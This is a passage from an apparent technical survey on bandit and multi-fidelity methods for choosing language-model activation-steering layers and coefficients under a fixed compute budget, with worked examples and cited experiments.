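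The bound gives no usable guarantee for the running example. On the bell curve above, the second-best configuration typically trails the best by about 0.035, so H₂ is about 1,630. With 5,000 pulls the bound is 20, but a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 5% would take about 560,000 pulls. The risks calculated in the previous section are much lower because the bound must hold for the least favourable scores possible, and because it counts a near-tie as an error.

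*Revisiting Simple Regret* gives a bound that suits an engineer who would accept any configuration within ε of the best. The bound has K/ε² in place of H₂, so it doesn't get worse when the best candidates are nearly tied. However, its constants are even looser, and for ε = 0.05 it would take about 74 million pulls to bring the bound down to 5%.

The theory establishes how the error falls as the budget grows, and that no method can improve on this much in general. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that for any method there are problems of difficulty H on which its error is at least about exp(−400T / (H log K)), where T is the budget and K is the number of arms. Halving's bound has the same form, including the log K factor, but the constants differ by a factor of thousands, so one method could still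 perform much better than another in practice.

Halving might work better if it accounted for differences in noise between configurations. A configuration near the point where text breaks down produces a mixture of zeros and high scores, so its average is less certain than that of one with steady scores. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) adapts halving to give noisier arms more pulls. In most of its tests, on simulated scores and film ratings, the adapted versions outperformed every earlier method tested.

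### A guarantee without random noise

The usual proofs treat every pull as an independent random draw. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, dropped this assumption and required only that each arm's score approaches some final value as the number of pulls grows, and that the search doesn't influence the scores. They were thinking of training machine learning models, where the score is a model's error after a given number of training steps.

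Steering with greedy decoding and a fixed prompt order also fits this description. Once the engineer has shuffled the prompts, nothing random remains, so each configuration's running average is a fixed sequence that ends at its average over all 2,000 prompts.

Let γ(t) be the largest distance, for any configuration, between its running average after t prompts and its final average. If γ(t) is smaller than half the gap between two configurations, their order after t prompts is already correct. Write tᵢ for the number of prompts at which γ falls to half of Δᵢ. Halving is certain to return the best arm if the budget exceeds

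2 × (number of rounds) × the largest value of i(1 + tᵢ).

Equal division can fail on any budget below K × t₂, because it has to give each of the K arms the t₂ pulls needed to tell the best arm from its closest rival. When the arms are evenly spaced in quality, halving needs roughly 4 log₂K pulls for every K pulls that equal division may need. That is about a quarter as many for 135 configurations, but with only ten or so, halving has no advantage on this measure.

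Nobody knows γ before the search, so the theorem can't certify a particular result. Jamieson and Talwalkar also prove a fallback limit, that holds for any budget, on how far halving's choice can be from the best. They describe it as a guarantee that halving never does much worse than equal division. But if γ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the limit for halving with 135 configurations and 5,000 pulls is about 24 times as large as the limit for equal division.

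Halving did better in their experiments than in this worst case. When they tuned a classifier with 100 candidate settings, halving reached the same low error more than ten times faster than equal division. On a film-rating task with 64 candidates, equal division took two to eight times as long as halving.

### Hyperband

Halving requires the engineer to decide how many configurations to start with. A long initial list is more likely to contain an excellent configuration, but each one gets fewer responses before the first cut. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperband*, avoid the choice by running halving several times with different starting numbers:

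1. Set the largest number of responses, R, that any configuration may receive, and the factor η by which each round shrinks the list.
2. Draw many configurations at random, give each a single response, keep the best 1/η, and multiply the responses per configuration by η. Continue until one has received R.
3. Start again with fewer configurations and more responses each.
4. Finish with a run that gives every configuration R responses and drops none early, which is plain random search.
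5. Return the best configuration from all the runs.

With R = 81 and η = 3 there are five runs, which Li and colleagues call brackets:

| Bracket | Configurations at the start | Responses each at the start | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 81 | 1 |

All five brackets use about 1,700 responses if every round starts from scratch, and fewer if the engineer reuses earlier scores. Li and colleagues prove that Hyperband's budget exceeds halving's by only logarithmic factors, even when the engineer doesn't know how quickly scores settle or how good the typical configuration is.

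In tests on image classifiers, Hyperband was more than ten times faster than model-based search on one dataset, but a model-based method with early stopping beat it on another. Repeating only the bracket with the most configurations did better than full Hyperband on two of the three datasets. Running the other brackets as a hedge therefore makes the search less efficient when early scores are already informative.

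Early scores are probably reliable in steering. A partly trained model's error can be a misleading guide to its final error, but a candidate's average score over four random prompts is an unbiased estimate of its average over all the prompts. The engineer also knows the approximate noise and has a finite list of candidates, and so can calculate the risk of discarding a good one in round one instead of hedging against it, as Hyperband does. Hyperband makes more sense for a new behaviour, when no pilot run has yet measured the noise.

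### Predicting a configuration from its neighbours

Halving and Hyperband treat configurations as unrelated. A good score at layer 30 with a coefficient of 2 does not affect how they treat layer 31, although adjacent layers often respond similarly. Model-based search, also called Bayesian optimisation, uses this similarity to choose the next trial.

The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) works as follows:

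1. Score some randomly chosen configurations.
2. Split them into a small group with the best scores and a large group with the rest.
3. Estimate how densely each group covers the layers and coefficients, spreading each tested point over its neighbours.
4. Generate candidates near the good group and test the one with the highest ratio of good density to poor density.
5. Add the result and return to step 2.

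If most of the good scores come from layers 28 to 34 and the poor ones are spread evenly across the layers, TPE will propose most of its new trials in that 28–34 range.

A Gaussian process makes an explicit prediction for every configuration:

1. State how strongly the utilities of two configurations should correlate, depending on how far apart they are.
2. Score a few configurations.
3. Compute a predicted utility and an uncertainty for every configuration, tested or not.
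4. Test the configuration with the best combination of the two, for example the prediction plus twice the uncertainty.
5. Update the predictions and return to step 4.

Suppose the engineer expects any configuration to have a true mean of 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and expects a correlation of 0.8 between adjacent layers at the same coefficient. Layer 30 scores 0.60 on 36 prompts, with a standard error of 0.05:

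| Layer | Prediction | Uncertainty | Prediction + 2 × uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30, tested | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 31, adjacent | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 50, too far to correlate | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

The next trial goes to layer 31. If layer 30 had scored 0.30 instead, the value for layer 31 would have been 0.49, and the search would have moved elsewhere. Using one layer's score to estimate its neighbour's value saves trials when nearby layers have similar scores, but the search may never test layer 31 if it works well and layer 30 does not.

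Model-based search lacks the kind of guarantee that halving has, and Jamieson and Talwalkar describe these methods as heuristic. Gaussian-process methods do have bounds on how quickly they approach the best option, but these assume that the stated correlations are right. Li and colleagues cite an example in which a poor choice of correlations reduced the rate of learning from polynomial to logarithmic. Robertson and colleagues found both broad, smooth optima and sharp, irregular ones among their behaviours, so no single correlation rule will suit them all. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result in its title holds up to logarithmic factors, even when arms are related. A guarantee that exploits structure is therefore possible in principle, but an engineer would still have to state correctly how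 layers and coefficients are related.

The only direct evidence from steering comes from Robertson and colleagues, who compared TPE with a grid of 39 configurations on Gemma 3 27B. TPE found a better configuration than the grid did in as few as 15 trials on average. This advantage comes partly from the options available to each method, since the grid's highest coefficient was 3 and the best coefficient the researchers eventually found was above 3 for eight of the 20 behaviours. They did not compare TPE with random search over the same options, or with halving.

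Their results also suggest that using information from neighbouring configurations can save many responses. TPE needed an average of 8.2 trials to get within 5% of its best result on the shortlist. At 100 prompts per trial, that is 820 responses, while the first two rounds of halving use 1,152 and still leave 34 configurations. However, an engineer can't tell during the search when TPE has got that close, and TPE uses all 100 prompts even on hopeless configurations.

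These methods are well suited to searching over two settings, a layer and a coefficient. Li and colleagues note that with many settings, standard Bayesian optimisation performs about as well as random search. Bayesian optimisation also gains little from the numbering of attention heads and neurons, because head 7 isn't more like head 8 than like head 20.

An engineer could combine the approaches by running halving until 17 configurations remain, then adding the untested neighbours of the leaders and continuing. The halving guarantee would cover only the original list. *Functional Multi-Armed Bandit and the Best Function Identification Problems* (Dorn, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) suggests another combination, in which each arm is a function to optimise and the aim is to find the one with the best optimum. For steering, each layer could be such a function, with the coefficient as its input.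 The method converged faster than halving and Hyperband when choosing among neural networks. Its guarantees apply to convex functions with known rates of convergence, and nobody has established either property for steering.

### Limiting the coefficients

Each coefficient the engineer rules out in advance leaves more pulls for the rest. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed how a model's output changes as the coefficient grows. They proved their results for a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens, but they also tested the predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts, including sycophancy.

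As the steering coefficient rises from zero, the total probability of the target concept's tokens increases along an S-shaped curve. The probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls, with unrelated tokens peaking before those of the target concept. At very high coefficients, a few tokens have nearly all the probability. In the simplified model, steering in either direction also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Near zero, this harm is proportional to the square of the coefficient, so doubling a small coefficient roughly quadruples it.

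The damage from steering eventually levels off as the coefficient grows, because transformers rescale the residual stream before using it. In the earlier two-number example, the steering vector is (2, 1), and the streams (1, 2) and (3, 0) from two different prompts point 63 degrees apart. With a coefficient of 100, they become (201, 102) and (203, 100), which are less than one degree apart. After rescaling they are almost identical, so the model produces nearly the same output for both prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens in real transformers as the coefficient grows without limit.

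One proposed rule has two steps. The engineer first finds α*, the largest coefficient at which the output has not yet clearly degenerated, then searches only between 0 and α* for the strongest effect within an acceptable loss of quality. Signs of degeneration include the probability collapsing onto a few tokens and the replies no longer depending on the prompt. The same rule applies to negative coefficients, which the engineer would use to make a model less sycophantic with a vector that points toward sycophancy. Coefficients don't carry over between layers, so the engineer has to find α* separately for each layer.

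If this removes three of the nine coefficients at each shortlisted layer, 90 configurations remain. Halving then needs seven rounds instead of eight, and can give each configuration seven responses in the first round. Under the earlier assumptions with separate prompts, the chance of losing a configuration at 0.70 in the first round falls from 4% to 1%.

The theory also suggests that utility at a given layer will usually have a single peak as the coefficient increases, because the effect rises while quality falls. An engineer can reasonably start with a low, a middle and a high coefficient, then add others near the best one. The real models mostly followed the S-shaped curve, but at some strengths punctuation dominated the output, so an engineer shouldn't rely on the curve to skip large parts of the range.

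### Steering several layers, or different layers for each input

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) tested steering all 4,960 possible triples of layers in two 8-billion-parameter models. They used yes-or-no questions about six personality traits. For each question, they compared the best triple with the one chosen by a greedy method, which steers each layer alone and then combines the three with the largest effects. The greedy method needs 32 steered runs per question.

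Averaged over all test questions, the greedy triples came within 2.6 percentage points of the best triples in every setting, and within one point in most. On questions where the unsteered model left room for improvement, they achieved 93 to 100% of the possible gain in Llama 3 8B and 68 to 98% in Aya Expanse 8B. This is probably because the effective layers lie close together in the middle of the network and their steering vectors point in similar directions, so one layer can substitute for another. Combining two layers added only a few thousandths to the probability beyond the sum of their separate effects. In a third of the Llama cases with room for improvement, the best triple included a bottom layer that had almost no effect.

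Both of these choices use the correct answer to each question and can change from one question to the next. An engineer who wants one fixed set of three layers has to rank layers by their average effect. On the questions with room for improvement, the set chosen this way fell short of the best fixed set by an average of 1.9 points across the 12 combinations of model and trait, and by at most 4.8 points. Testing layers one at a time is therefore a good way to find combinations, provided the engineer checks the result.

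Steering more layers also increases the total strength of the intervention. For one trait in Llama, steering the layer with the best average effect raised the probability of the matching answer from 82% to 89%, while steering the top three layers at full strength lowered it to 74%. Nelwan and Wicaksono also tested a gentler rule that divides the coefficient by the square root of the number of layers. An engineer who moves from one layer to three should search for a new coefficient, starting from a lower value.

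Choosing layers for each input could steer better than any fixed set, but a deployed system has no correct answers to guide the choice. Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a small network to rank the layers from the prompt alone. It achieved 93% of the best possible gain in Llama and 66% in Aya. They then tried a simpler system with two fixed sets of three layers, one for questions where "Yes" matches the trait and one for questions where "No" does. A classifier predicted which set to use. With the same rule for deciding how many layers to steer, the simpler system matched or beat the network in 19 of 24 settings, so most of the benefit came from predicting which answer matches the trait. That prediction has no obvious equivalent in free text. For behaviours such as sycophancy in open conversation, these results give little reason to use the budget on choosing layers per input before finding one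 good configuration.

### Bandits over neurons

Pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, is the nearest applied analogue to a bandit search over steering sites. *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ameen and Vadera, 2026) treats each neuron as an arm. Each pull involves switching one neuron off, measuring how the network's error changes on a small batch of data, and switching the neuron back on. When the fixed budget runs out, the method permanently removes the neurons that appeared safest to remove.

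One of their rules for choosing the next neuron is UCB1, which picks the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of pulls so far and n the number for that neuron. After 1,000 pulls, a neuron with an average of 0.60 from 50 pulls has a value of 1.13, while one with 0.50 from only 5 pulls has 2.16 and gets the next pull. Another rule, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible success rate for every neuron from the results so far and tests the neuron with the highest draw. These two ranked highest on the deep-learning tasks, where several of the bandit rules significantly outperformed pruning by the size of a neuron's weights.

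The companion paper, *Loss-Aware Feature-Map Pruning in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), applies the same idea to image networks. In a small digit-recognition network, the scores from the bandit search agreed strongly with those from testing every candidate directly. Testing 1,000 candidates directly on 600 batches each would take 600,000 tests, so a bandit search saves compute if its budget is far below that.

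Pruning is easier than finding the best steering configuration because it selects a whole group of neurons, and including one that is slightly worse than another does little harm. UCB1 and Thompson sampling were designed to collect reward during the search, and the pruning papers give no bound on the chance of a wrong choice. The budget is also tighter for steering individual heads or neurons. With 1,024 attention heads and a single coefficient, UCB1 would use 1,024 of the 5,000 pulls to try each head once, and halving would need a budget of at least 10,240 pulls. An engineer who wants to steer at this level therefore has to shorten the list of candidates first, for instance with gradient-based estimates.

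## Starting with cheaper trials

Halving saves compute by giving most configurations only a few full trials, each a free-text response scored by a judge. An engineer can also reduce the compute each trial needs, for instance by asking a multiple-choice question instead of an open one. Bandit theorists call such a substitute a lower fidelity. It still involves steering the model, unlike the geometric scores, but it may not measure quite the same thing as a full trial.

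### What each cheap trial leaves out

| Cheap trial | What it leaves out | Likely distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer prompts | Nothing | More noise |
| Multiple-choice question | The text of the response | Scores too high where steering garbles text |
| Answer-token probability | The text, and which answer wins | Credit for shifts that change no answer |
| First 64 tokens only | The rest of the response | Scores too high where text breaks down late |
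| Smaller judge | Some care in scoring | Errors that vary with length and style |
| Smaller model of the same family | The model itself | A different best layer and coefficient |

Multiple-choice questions save the most because they don't need a judge, but they can't detect incoherence. A steering coefficient that makes the model repeat itself endlessly may still lead it to pick the right letter. Measuring the probability of the right letter gives more detail but can overstate the effect of steering. If steering raises the probability of the honest answer from 5% to 40%, the score improves a lot, yet the model still gives the flattering answer.

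Hundia and colleagues tested the same behaviours and models in multiple choice and free text, and the results sometimes differed sharply. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering barely raised sycophancy in multiple choice, where the unsteered model already chose most of the sycophantic answers. In free text, steering with vectors averaged over the response raised the score from 0.39 to 0.89. In Qwen3.5 9B, steering raised the survival instinct score from 0.48 to 0.80 in multiple choice but barely raised it in free text. The vectors differed as well as the questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

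It is unclear whether the two formats favour the same layers. Hundia and colleagues found that d′ worked in both, but they computed it from separate activations for each format, so their result doesn't show whether the layers match. Billa's one-word tests favoured late layers and Robertson and colleagues' free-text tests in Gemma 3 27B favoured middle ones, but the two studies used different models and behaviours. An engineer should therefore compare the formats directly before using one to choose layers for the other.

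Shorter responses save less. Cutting responses from 256 tokens to 64 reduces generation from about 2.4 seconds to 0.6, so with 0.3 seconds of judging, a trial takes a third as long. A smaller judge saves very little and may be easier to mislead. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) scored judges on susceptibility to 12 biases, where higher is worse. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 35, while four stronger models from 2025 scored between 10 and 12. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also much older than the others, so this isn't a clean test of size.

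Switching to a smaller model changes a trial the most, because the smaller model has its own vectors and usually fewer layers. For example, layer 30 of 60 has no exact counterpart in a 26-layer model. The engineer can match layers by relative depth, but has to check that the match holds for the behaviour in question.

### Noise shrinks with more trials and bias does not

Suppose configuration A has a true mean of 0.70 and configuration B has 0.60. Multiple-choice scores are 0.08 too low for A and 0.09 too high for B, so they average 0.62 and 0.69. With a standard deviation of 0.30 and separate prompts, these are the chances that B has the higher average:

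| Trials of each | Full trials | Multiple-choice trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 23% | 70% |
| 100 | 1% | 95% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Running the full trial on fewer prompts makes its results noisier, which the engineer can fix by adding prompts. If the trial uses multiple-choice questions instead, adding more of them only makes the engineer more confident in the wrong choice of place.

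*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method can avoid this problem using cheap scores alone, unless something is known about the bias. The cheap scores could be accurate, with B really better, or wrong in the way just described, with A better. Both cases produce the same cheap scores, so any search using only those scores must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. Another version of the paper includes a simulation in which selection by a biased judge alone never found the best option.

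### Fewer prompts as the cheap trial

Research on evaluating language models has concentrated on the unbiased case. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, choose among configurations that each combine a model, a way of prompting and a temperature. Their method, GittinsEval, scores configurations on small batches of benchmark questions and works as follows:

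1. Keep an estimate of each configuration's average score, with its uncertainty.
2. For each configuration, calculate how good the best alternative would have to be before further testing stopped being worth its cost. This number is the Gittins index.
3. Test the configuration with the highest index on another batch, and update its estimate.
4. When someone needs an answer, recommend the configuration with the highest estimate minus one standard deviation.

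The index is higher for configurations that look good, have had little testing or take little compute to run. The recommendation is more cautious because it subtracts the uncertainty from the estimate. A configuration estimated at 0.62 with an uncertainty of 0.10 scores 0.52, so it ranks below one estimated at 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.02, which scores 0.58.

On four benchmarks, GittinsEval often came very close to the best configuration using 1 to 2% of the evaluations needed to test every configuration on every question. In the running example, testing all 135 shortlisted configurations on 2,000 prompts would take 270,000 pulls, and the budget of 5,000 is 1.9% of that. The comparison is encouraging, although two neighbouring steering layers may be harder to separate than two different language models. Also, the classical proof that Gittins indices are optimal assumes that the searcher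 fully evaluates a configuration before choosing it, but GittinsEval can choose one without doing so.

Xie and colleagues describe several related systems, including BanditEval, which exploits similarities in how configurations score across questions, and TRIPLE, which combines successive halving with predictions of final performance. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses prompts as the arms instead of configurations. It measures one model's behaviour and allocates repeated generations to the prompts where they are expected to be most informative. This could help when outputs are sampled randomly, but not with greedy decoding.

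### When a biased score can eliminate a configuration

*The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit* (Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to use biased trials safely. The searcher chooses both an arm and a level at which to test it. A trial at level m uses λₘ of the budget, and an arm's mean at that level differs from its true mean by at most ξₘ. The searcher has to know λₘ and ξₘ in advance. ξ is zero at the level that uses the most budget per trial.

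Suppose multiple-choice scores may be off by 0.1 in either direction, and ignore sampling error for now:

| Configuration | Cheap score | Possible true mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.37 to 0.57 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 |

The engineer can eliminate C because its highest possible mean is below A's lowest. B scores 0.15 lower than A but might still be better. Each early score may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, so the engineer can eliminate the lower of two only if they differ by more than 0.2.

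Sampling error increases the required difference. With 100 cheap trials of each configuration and the usual standard deviation of 0.30, a 95% allowance for one comparison adds 0.07, so the difference has to exceed 0.27. C trails A by 0.29, so it is still dropped. *Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (Poiani, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) uses a wider allowance that covers every comparison throughout the search. For 135 configurations, two levels and a 5% chance of error, that allowance is 0.37 after 100 trials, so the difference would have to exceed 0.57.

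The method tests all remaining arms at the level that uses the least budget per trial, eliminates those it can, and then moves up to the next level. An arm is certain to be eliminated at a given level only if its true mean is more than 4ξ below the best, because bias can reduce the observed difference by 2ξ and the rule requires the observed difference to exceed 2ξ. With ξ = 0.1, the true difference has to exceed 0.4. On the bell curve used earlier, with the best configuration at 0.70, only about 11 of the 135 configurations are that far below the best.

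The search also has to leave the cheap level in time. Even a perfect cheap average leaves the true mean uncertain by 0.1 either way. Kandasamy and colleagues therefore move an arm up once its sampling uncertainty falls to a threshold, which for ordinary noise is

ξₘ × √(λₘ / λₘ₊₁).

If a smaller trial uses a twentieth as much of the budget as a full one, the threshold is 0.1 × √(1/20), or about 0.02. The method was designed to collect reward during the search, but the reason for moving on also applies to best-arm identification.

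Poiani and colleagues' 2022 experiments show how much this matters. They compared costs with a standard elimination method that uses only full trials, on two artificial problems and on choosing a first move in the dice game Yahtzee:

| Method | 2,000 arms | 1,000 arms | Yahtzee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full trials only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cheap levels first | 11% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Cheap levels first, using a bound on changes in order | 2.5% | 6.4% | 0.001% |
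| Cheap levels for as long as possible | 212% | 3,330% | 343% |

Staying too long at the low-budget levels used between 2 and 33 times as much budget as ignoring them. The large savings come from favourable conditions, since the bounds were known and the highest-budget level of the first problem used 1,000 times as much budget as the lowest.

The third method uses the fact that a shared error doesn't affect a comparison. If multiple-choice scores are 0.1 too high for every configuration, the order is still correct. The method therefore depends on the largest difference between any two configurations' errors, which Poiani and colleagues call γ. The required difference between two scores from cheaper trials is then γ plus sampling error, instead of 2ξ plus sampling error. If all the errors lie between 0 and 0.1, γ is at most 0.1. A judge's error may be nearly the same for every configuration,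 because Robertson and colleagues' three judges differed widely in leniency but ranked configurations similarly.

### Choosing the level for each configuration

Once full trials have measured a good configuration, reduced trials can eliminate more of the others. If the good configuration's true mean is 0.70, a configuration that scores below 0.60 in reduced trials can't be better, apart from sampling error. The margin is 0.1 instead of 0.2 because only the score from the reduced trials may be biased.

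Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited*, use this margin in a lower bound on the cost of finding the best arm. For a rival k tested at level m, the gap is

Δₖₘ = leader's true mean − (rival's mean at level m + ξₘ),

and the total cost is at least proportional to

ln(1/δ) × the sum over all arms of the smallest λₘ / Δₖₘ²,

where δ is the permitted chance of error. Only levels with a positive gap count. The leader has a similar term, which compares its lowest possible mean with the runner-up.

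With the leader at 0.70, full trials costing 1 and cheap trials costing 1/20, three rivals might look like this:

| Rival's true mean | Cheap mean | Gap, full trials | Gap, cheap trials | Relative cost, full | Relative cost, cheap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 44 | 125 |
| 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 156 | Impossible |

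Cheaper trials are nearly eight times as efficient as full trials for the poor rival. For the middling rival, they use almost three times as much of the budget as full trials, and for the close rival, they can never show which is better.

This formula is a rough guide. *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (Poiani, Degenne and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter lower bound, which is eight times as large in a simple case with two arms and one level. It also gives an algorithm that approaches this bound as the permitted chance of error goes to zero. Wang and colleagues' algorithms need an upper limit on the best arm's mean and a lower limit on the second-best's. Poiani and colleagues report a mistake in the proofs for those algorithms, and their tests suggest that the algorithms may fail to stop.

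One of the 2024 examples has five arms. Four have a true mean of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.6. Cheap trials score every arm 0.1 too low, and a full trial costs ten times as much as a cheap one. In the most efficient plan, 62% of the total cost goes to full trials of the best arm and the rest to cheap trials of the other four. The searcher doesn't know at the start which arm is best, so the algorithm has to move toward this split as it learns. Poiani and colleagues proved that one level per arm is nearly always enough when there are two arms, but whether this holds for more arms is an open question.

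These results concern the fixed-confidence goal, while the engineer in the running example has a fixed budget. The same elimination rule can still serve as a screen:

1. Give each of the 135 configurations 100 multiple-choice trials, for the price of 675 full trials.
2. Give the five with the highest scores 100 full trials each.
3. Eliminate every configuration whose cheap score is more than 0.17 below the leader's full score. This allows 0.1 for bias and 0.07 for sampling error.

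If the multiple-choice scores have no bias and the leading configuration is at 0.70, about 25 configurations remain after using as much compute as 1,175 full trials. The first two rounds of halving use about the same amount and leave 34. Even in this favourable case, multiple-choice trials offer only a small advantage, so using fewer prompts is the simpler and safer choice for this search.

Biased trials are easier to justify when the list of candidates is too long for halving. With 1,024 attention heads, a budget of 5,000 pulls is too small for halving to start. Twenty multiple-choice trials of every head would use about as much of the budget as 1,000 full trials, and would at least eliminate the heads that are far behind the best.

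### If the assumed bias is too small

An engineer who underestimates the bias of cheaper trials can eliminate the best configuration. Suppose the best configuration has a true mean of 0.70 but a mean of 0.60 in cheaper trials, while another has a true mean of 0.62 but a mean of 0.72 in cheaper trials. Both errors are 0.10, but the engineer assumes they are at most 0.05 and eliminates any configuration that trails another by more than 0.10 plus sampling error. The best configuration trails by 0.12, so this rule eliminates it 12% of the time after 100 cheaper trials of each configuration, 44% after 1,000 and 68% after 2,000. With the correct bound of 0.10, this would almost never happen.

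The engineer can estimate the bias by running both reduced and full trials on some configurations. These should include early and late layers and low and high coefficients, because the error is probably largest where text starts to break down. For each configuration, the engineer subtracts the reduced trial's average score from the full trial's. The average of these differences is the shift common to all configurations, and their spread shows how much the reduced trials can misrank them.

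Part of the spread is sampling noise. Suppose 12 configurations each get 100 full and 400 cheap trials on separate prompts. Each difference then has a standard error of

0.30 × √(1/100 + 1/400) = 0.034.

If the observed differences have a standard deviation of 0.060, the real spread is about √(0.060² − 0.034²), or 0.05.

The largest error among the 12 would probably be too small a bound for some untested configurations. If the errors follow a bell curve with this spread, the largest of 12 is typically about 0.10 away from the shared shift, but the largest of 135 is about 0.14. Estimating the bound also uses as much of the budget as 1,440 full trials, although the 1,200 full trials it includes also count towards the search. The theorems assume that the searcher knows the bound, so their guarantee doesn't apply to an estimated bound.

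### Correcting cheap scores with trusted ones

Full trials can also correct cheap scores directly, without any assumed limit on the bias. Suppose a configuration averages 0.66 in full trials on 50 prompts. Its cheap scores average 0.70 on those prompts and 0.64 on all 2,000. The 50 prompts were apparently easier than usual, so 0.66 is probably too high. A control variate adjusts for this:

corrected average = full average − β × (cheap average on the same prompts − cheap average on all prompts).

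With β = 0.5, the result is 0.66 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.63. A constant error in the cheap scores cancels because it appears in both cheap averages. The cheap scores only have to rise and fall with the full trial's scores from prompt to prompt.

Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy*, build this correction into a search for the best arm. If the full and cheap scores have a correlation of ρ and the cheap mean is known, the right β reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² of its original value. The number of full trials falls in the same proportion. In steering, the cheap mean isn't free, because the engineer has to run cheap trials for every configuration. With the best mix of the two kinds of trial, the cost of reaching a given precision, compared with using full trials alone, is:

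| Correlation | Cheap trials free | Cheap trials at 1/20 of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 91% | 104% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 41% |

A weak proxy slightly increases the compute the search needs. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Limited Control Variates* (2026) also warns that estimating the proxy's mean from samples can worsen results. The engineer should measure the correlation between the proxy and the full trial in a pilot, and expect little benefit unless it is well above 0.6.

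Having to estimate the correlation can also make a search stop too soon, because plugging in an estimate of the remaining variance tends to understate the uncertainty in the search's averages. Ma and colleagues' algorithm uses an upper confidence limit on that variance, which keeps the error guarantee for normally distributed scores. In a replay of car-loan pricing data, with language models and a statistical model supplying the proxy scores, the algorithm needed up to 61% fewer direct observations.

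*Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of correction to collect more reward during a search. The method works whatever the size of the bias, as long as the searcher sees both scores for the same trials. This is a practical advantage over the elimination rules, which need a bound on the bias that the engineer may get wrong. The method reduced losses in tests on choosing a language model and recommending videos.

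When a cheaper trial uses a small judge, the engineer can recheck some of the responses it scored with a trusted judge or a human. Prediction-powered inference adds the average correction from the rechecked responses to the small judge's average. The engineer has to account for how those responses were chosen. Suppose the small judge gives 200 responses an average score of 0.62, with 100 high scores and 100 low ones. The engineer rechecks a random half of the high scores, which are 0.10 too high on average, and a random tenth of the low ones, which are 0.05 too low on average.

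A plain average over the 60 rechecked responses gives a correction of −0.075. That is wrong, because high scores make up five sixths of the rechecks but only half of the responses. Ao and colleagues divide each correction by its response's chance of being rechecked, so each high response counts as two and each low one as ten:

(50 × 2 × (−0.10) + 10 × 10 × 0.05) / 200 = −0.025.

The corrected average is 0.595, compared with 0.545 for the plain average. Rechecking more responses at the same rates would not have removed the plain average's error. Every response needs some chance of a recheck, or the correction could miss an entire group.

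For steering, this method is most useful when the trusted score comes from a person, because replacing an automatic judge with a cheaper one saves little. Ao and colleagues give example prices of $0.01 for an automatic score and $0.20 for a human one. They also show that one human answer can sometimes score several configurations. In a hallucination test, for instance, a reviewer could establish the correct answer to a factual question once, and the engineer could then check every configuration's response against it.

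## Deciding when to stop and what is then guaranteed

Every search described so far ends when its budget runs out. An engineer might prefer to stop once the evidence is strong enough, which is the fixed-confidence goal. Stopping then saves pulls when one configuration is clearly best, and shows when 5,000 pulls are too few. No published steering search appears to stop this way, so the guarantees below come from bandit theory and from statistics for online experiments.

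### Why stopping at the first significant lead goes wrong

Suppose two configurations have the same true mean. The engineer compares their averages after every 20 prompts and stops as soon as an ordinary test finds a difference at the 5% level. One test would raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but every extra look is another chance of one. For normally distributed scores, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

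| Looks | Chance of a false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |

The 2,000 search prompts allow 100 looks at the results, so when the configurations don't differ, the engineer would still announce a difference in 37% of searches. If one configuration were very slightly better, about half of the announcements would name the worse one.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same problem in simulated surveys where respondents chose at random between invented profiles. Checking ordinary p-values after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, severely inflated the false positive rate. A test designed for repeated checks kept the rate below 5%.

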